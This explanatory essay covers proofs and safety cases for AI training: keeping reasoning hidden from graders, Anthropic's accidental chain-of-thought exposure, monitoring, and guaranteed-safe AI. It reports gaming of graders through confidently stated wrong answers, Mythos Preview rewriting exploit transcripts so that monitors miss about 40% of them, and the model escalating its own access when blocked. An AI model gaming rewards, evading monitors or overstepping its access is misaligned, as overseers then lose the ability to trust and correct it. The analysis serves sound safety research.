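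OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. This requirement can be written as R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y), meaning that the score R must not change when only the reasoning c changes. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It compares two possible runs, so the scores from one run can't confirm it.

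Anthropic also aimed to keep reward code from accessing the model's reasoning, but a technical error gave it access in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes during the training of Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final Mythos Preview model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

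*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes this as at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The critique proposes reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. It also proposes changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode to see whether the reward changes, which tests the noninterference equation directly.

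Reading 100 examples would almost certainly have exposed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 examples are sound is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Reading 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of turning up an episode with the smaller error, and raising that chance to 95% would have required about 30,000 examples. Redwood Research estimates that it would take a couple of person-weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training. A proof would therefore be most valuable for rare leaks and for tasks that nobody has written yet.

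The proof can be short if the program is designed for it. Suppose the shared training code removes the reasoning c and passes only x and y to each grader, and a grader can depend on nothing else. Then, for any grader a team plugs in, R(x, c, y) = r(x, y) for some function r, so R doesn't depend on c.

Justifying those assumptions would be most of the work. The code that separates the reasoning from the answer might fail when the model omits the marker between them. A grader might read the full transcript from a log file. Information can also leak without anyone copying the text, for instance if a program skips a test whenever the reasoning contains a certain word. Programmers can track such leaks by labeling the reasoning as restricted. The label spreads to every value computed from a restricted value, or in a branch that depends on one, and it must not reach the reward.

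Developers may also want exceptions. A penalty for long reasoning violates the equation because it makes the reward depend on the length of c. If that dependence is acceptable, the requirement becomes R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y) whenever c and c′ have the same length. Someone has to decide which exceptions to allow before the theorem can be stated.

Even when the equation holds, training still changes the reasoning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update for one attempt is the reward times the gradient of log π(c, y | x), where π is the probability that the model gives to the reasoning and answer together. This splits into two terms:

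r(x, y) ∇log π(c | x) + r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x, c)

The first term makes reasoning more likely if it came before a high-scoring answer. Noninterference ensures only that honest and misleading reasoning receive the same reward if they lead to the same answer. A Redwood Research contributor guesses that most of the pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models has sources other than these accidents. Graders do see a model's answers, and habits the model learns in its answers may carry over to its reasoning.

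The reasoning can also influence training other than through the reward. Some of the data for an earlier stage of Mythos Preview's training came from transcripts of previous models, and Anthropic had filtered those transcripts using tools with access to the reasoning. A theorem about the reward function would not cover that filter, so the proof would have to include every program that selects training data.

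### Why outcomes resist proof

No theorem can guarantee that a correct training program will produce an accurate model from every dataset. If somebody reverses all the labels, for example, the program learns the reversed answers. A theorem about accuracy therefore needs an assumption about the data, and even perfect data is not enough to guarantee correct answers on new inputs.

A guarantee about a model's accuracy on new inputs has to assume something about which rules determine the right answers in the world. Suppose only four inputs exist, each with a right answer of yes or no, and training shows the model three of them. There are 16 possible rules, which form eight pairs that agree on the three training inputs and differ on the fourth. Whatever the model answers for the fourth input, it is wrong under one rule in each pair. Even error bounds from fresh test examples assume that future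 inputs will resemble those examples.

Proving how a model behaves on every input is hard because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any computer to check one at a time. Methods that cover many inputs at once rely on worst-case bounds, which, like the bounds on altered training data, tend to loosen as networks grow.

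Proving something about a model's goals would require a definition of those goals that a program could check against the model's weights, and nobody has one. Developers can substitute something measurable, but the model may satisfy the substitute without doing what they wanted. Anthropic tested its monitoring on ways of exploiting the reward, including stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. This behaviour would satisfy the specification "the grader accepts the answer", and the monitoring did not reliably detect it.

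OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with an alert that automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express. A programmer could prove that after an alert the program makes no further update until a person approves it, but not that the monitor raises an alert for every misaligned action, which is an empirical question. In Anthropic's tests, its monitoring detected about 90% of the reward exploits often enough to rate them as severe. The testers then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of exploits that the monitoring reliably detected, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these exploits then fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

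### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proofs could nevertheless cover the behaviour of powerful AI systems, and that only proof can guarantee control of AI systems with general abilities. Their case relies on proofs that can be hard to find but easy to check, so people could use a proof from an AI system that they don't trust. They also hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

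*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) identifies three components that such a guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

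Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls the heater in a water tank that must never exceed 90 degrees, and that at full power the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute. Once a minute, a small verified program reads the temperature and turns the heater off for the next minute if the reading is above 88. If the tank starts below 90 degrees and never warms up with the heater off, then by induction it never exceeds 90. The proof does not depend on how the AI system works, so the system could be a network of any size trained by faulty code.

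The proof depends on the thermometer being accurate. If it reads 3 degrees too low, the tank can reach 93. Dickson (2024) argues more generally, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, and that their conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He argues that the threats people most want to exclude involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Two numbers are enough to model the tank, but no comparable equation describes how a paragraph of advice will affect its reader.

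Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. If the thermometer is accurate to within 3 degrees, the program can cut the power at readings above 85, and the guarantee holds again. Engineers design bridges and aircraft with similar margins. This reply is strong when the danger is a physical quantity with known limits, but weaker when a capable system might search for whatever the model leaves out, such as a second heater. The false Collatz proof shows that such a search can succeed even in pure mathematics.

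AI developers have so far aimed for safety cases, a more modest goal than mathematical proof of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It can include proofs about code and information flow alongside test results about behaviour. In a set of outlines for safety cases, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible" and says a safety case would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

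Since 2024, proofs about short programs have become easy to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires. This strengthens their side of the argument but does not settle it. The CLEVER audit showed that specifications are often wrong even for small exercises, and easier proofs do not help when nobody can state the property to be proved or check the world model.

### What verified code would contribute to alignment

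Alignment research looks for ways to train AI systems to do what people intend. Suppose a training method is expected to produce a well-behaved model. That expectation has the form

method sound and code correct and assumptions true ⇒ model behaves well

The assumptions concern matters such as the data and the hardware. If the model misbehaves, at least one of the three conditions on the left is false. Proving the code correct establishes one of them, so researchers can no longer blame the failure on a faulty implementation of a correct method, as they could with OpenAI's reversed reward.

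A model can behave well in tests even if the method is unsound, and code can implement an unsound method correctly, so neither good test results nor correct code proves that the method is sound.

During early internal use, Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying actions, such as escalating its own access when something blocked it. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the model generalizing badly from its training, but believes that errors in constructing the training tasks may also have contributed. A proof that each task's reward program met its specification would help separate these explanations by ruling out some of those errors. It would not rule out a specification that contradicted the instructions given to the model, a mismatch Anthropic also checks for before training.

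Anthropic responded by adding tasks that tempt the model to take such actions and penalize it if it does. These tasks give no reward for completing the work, because rewarding completion could encourage the model to misbehave more discreetly. A programmer could prove that the reward does not depend on whether the model finished the work, using the same kind of equation as for the reasoning text. Anthropic deliberately made the new tasks unlike its evaluations and did not try to recreate the settings where the worst behaviour had occurred. Any improvement in those settings would have to come from generalization, which a proof about the reward cannot establish.
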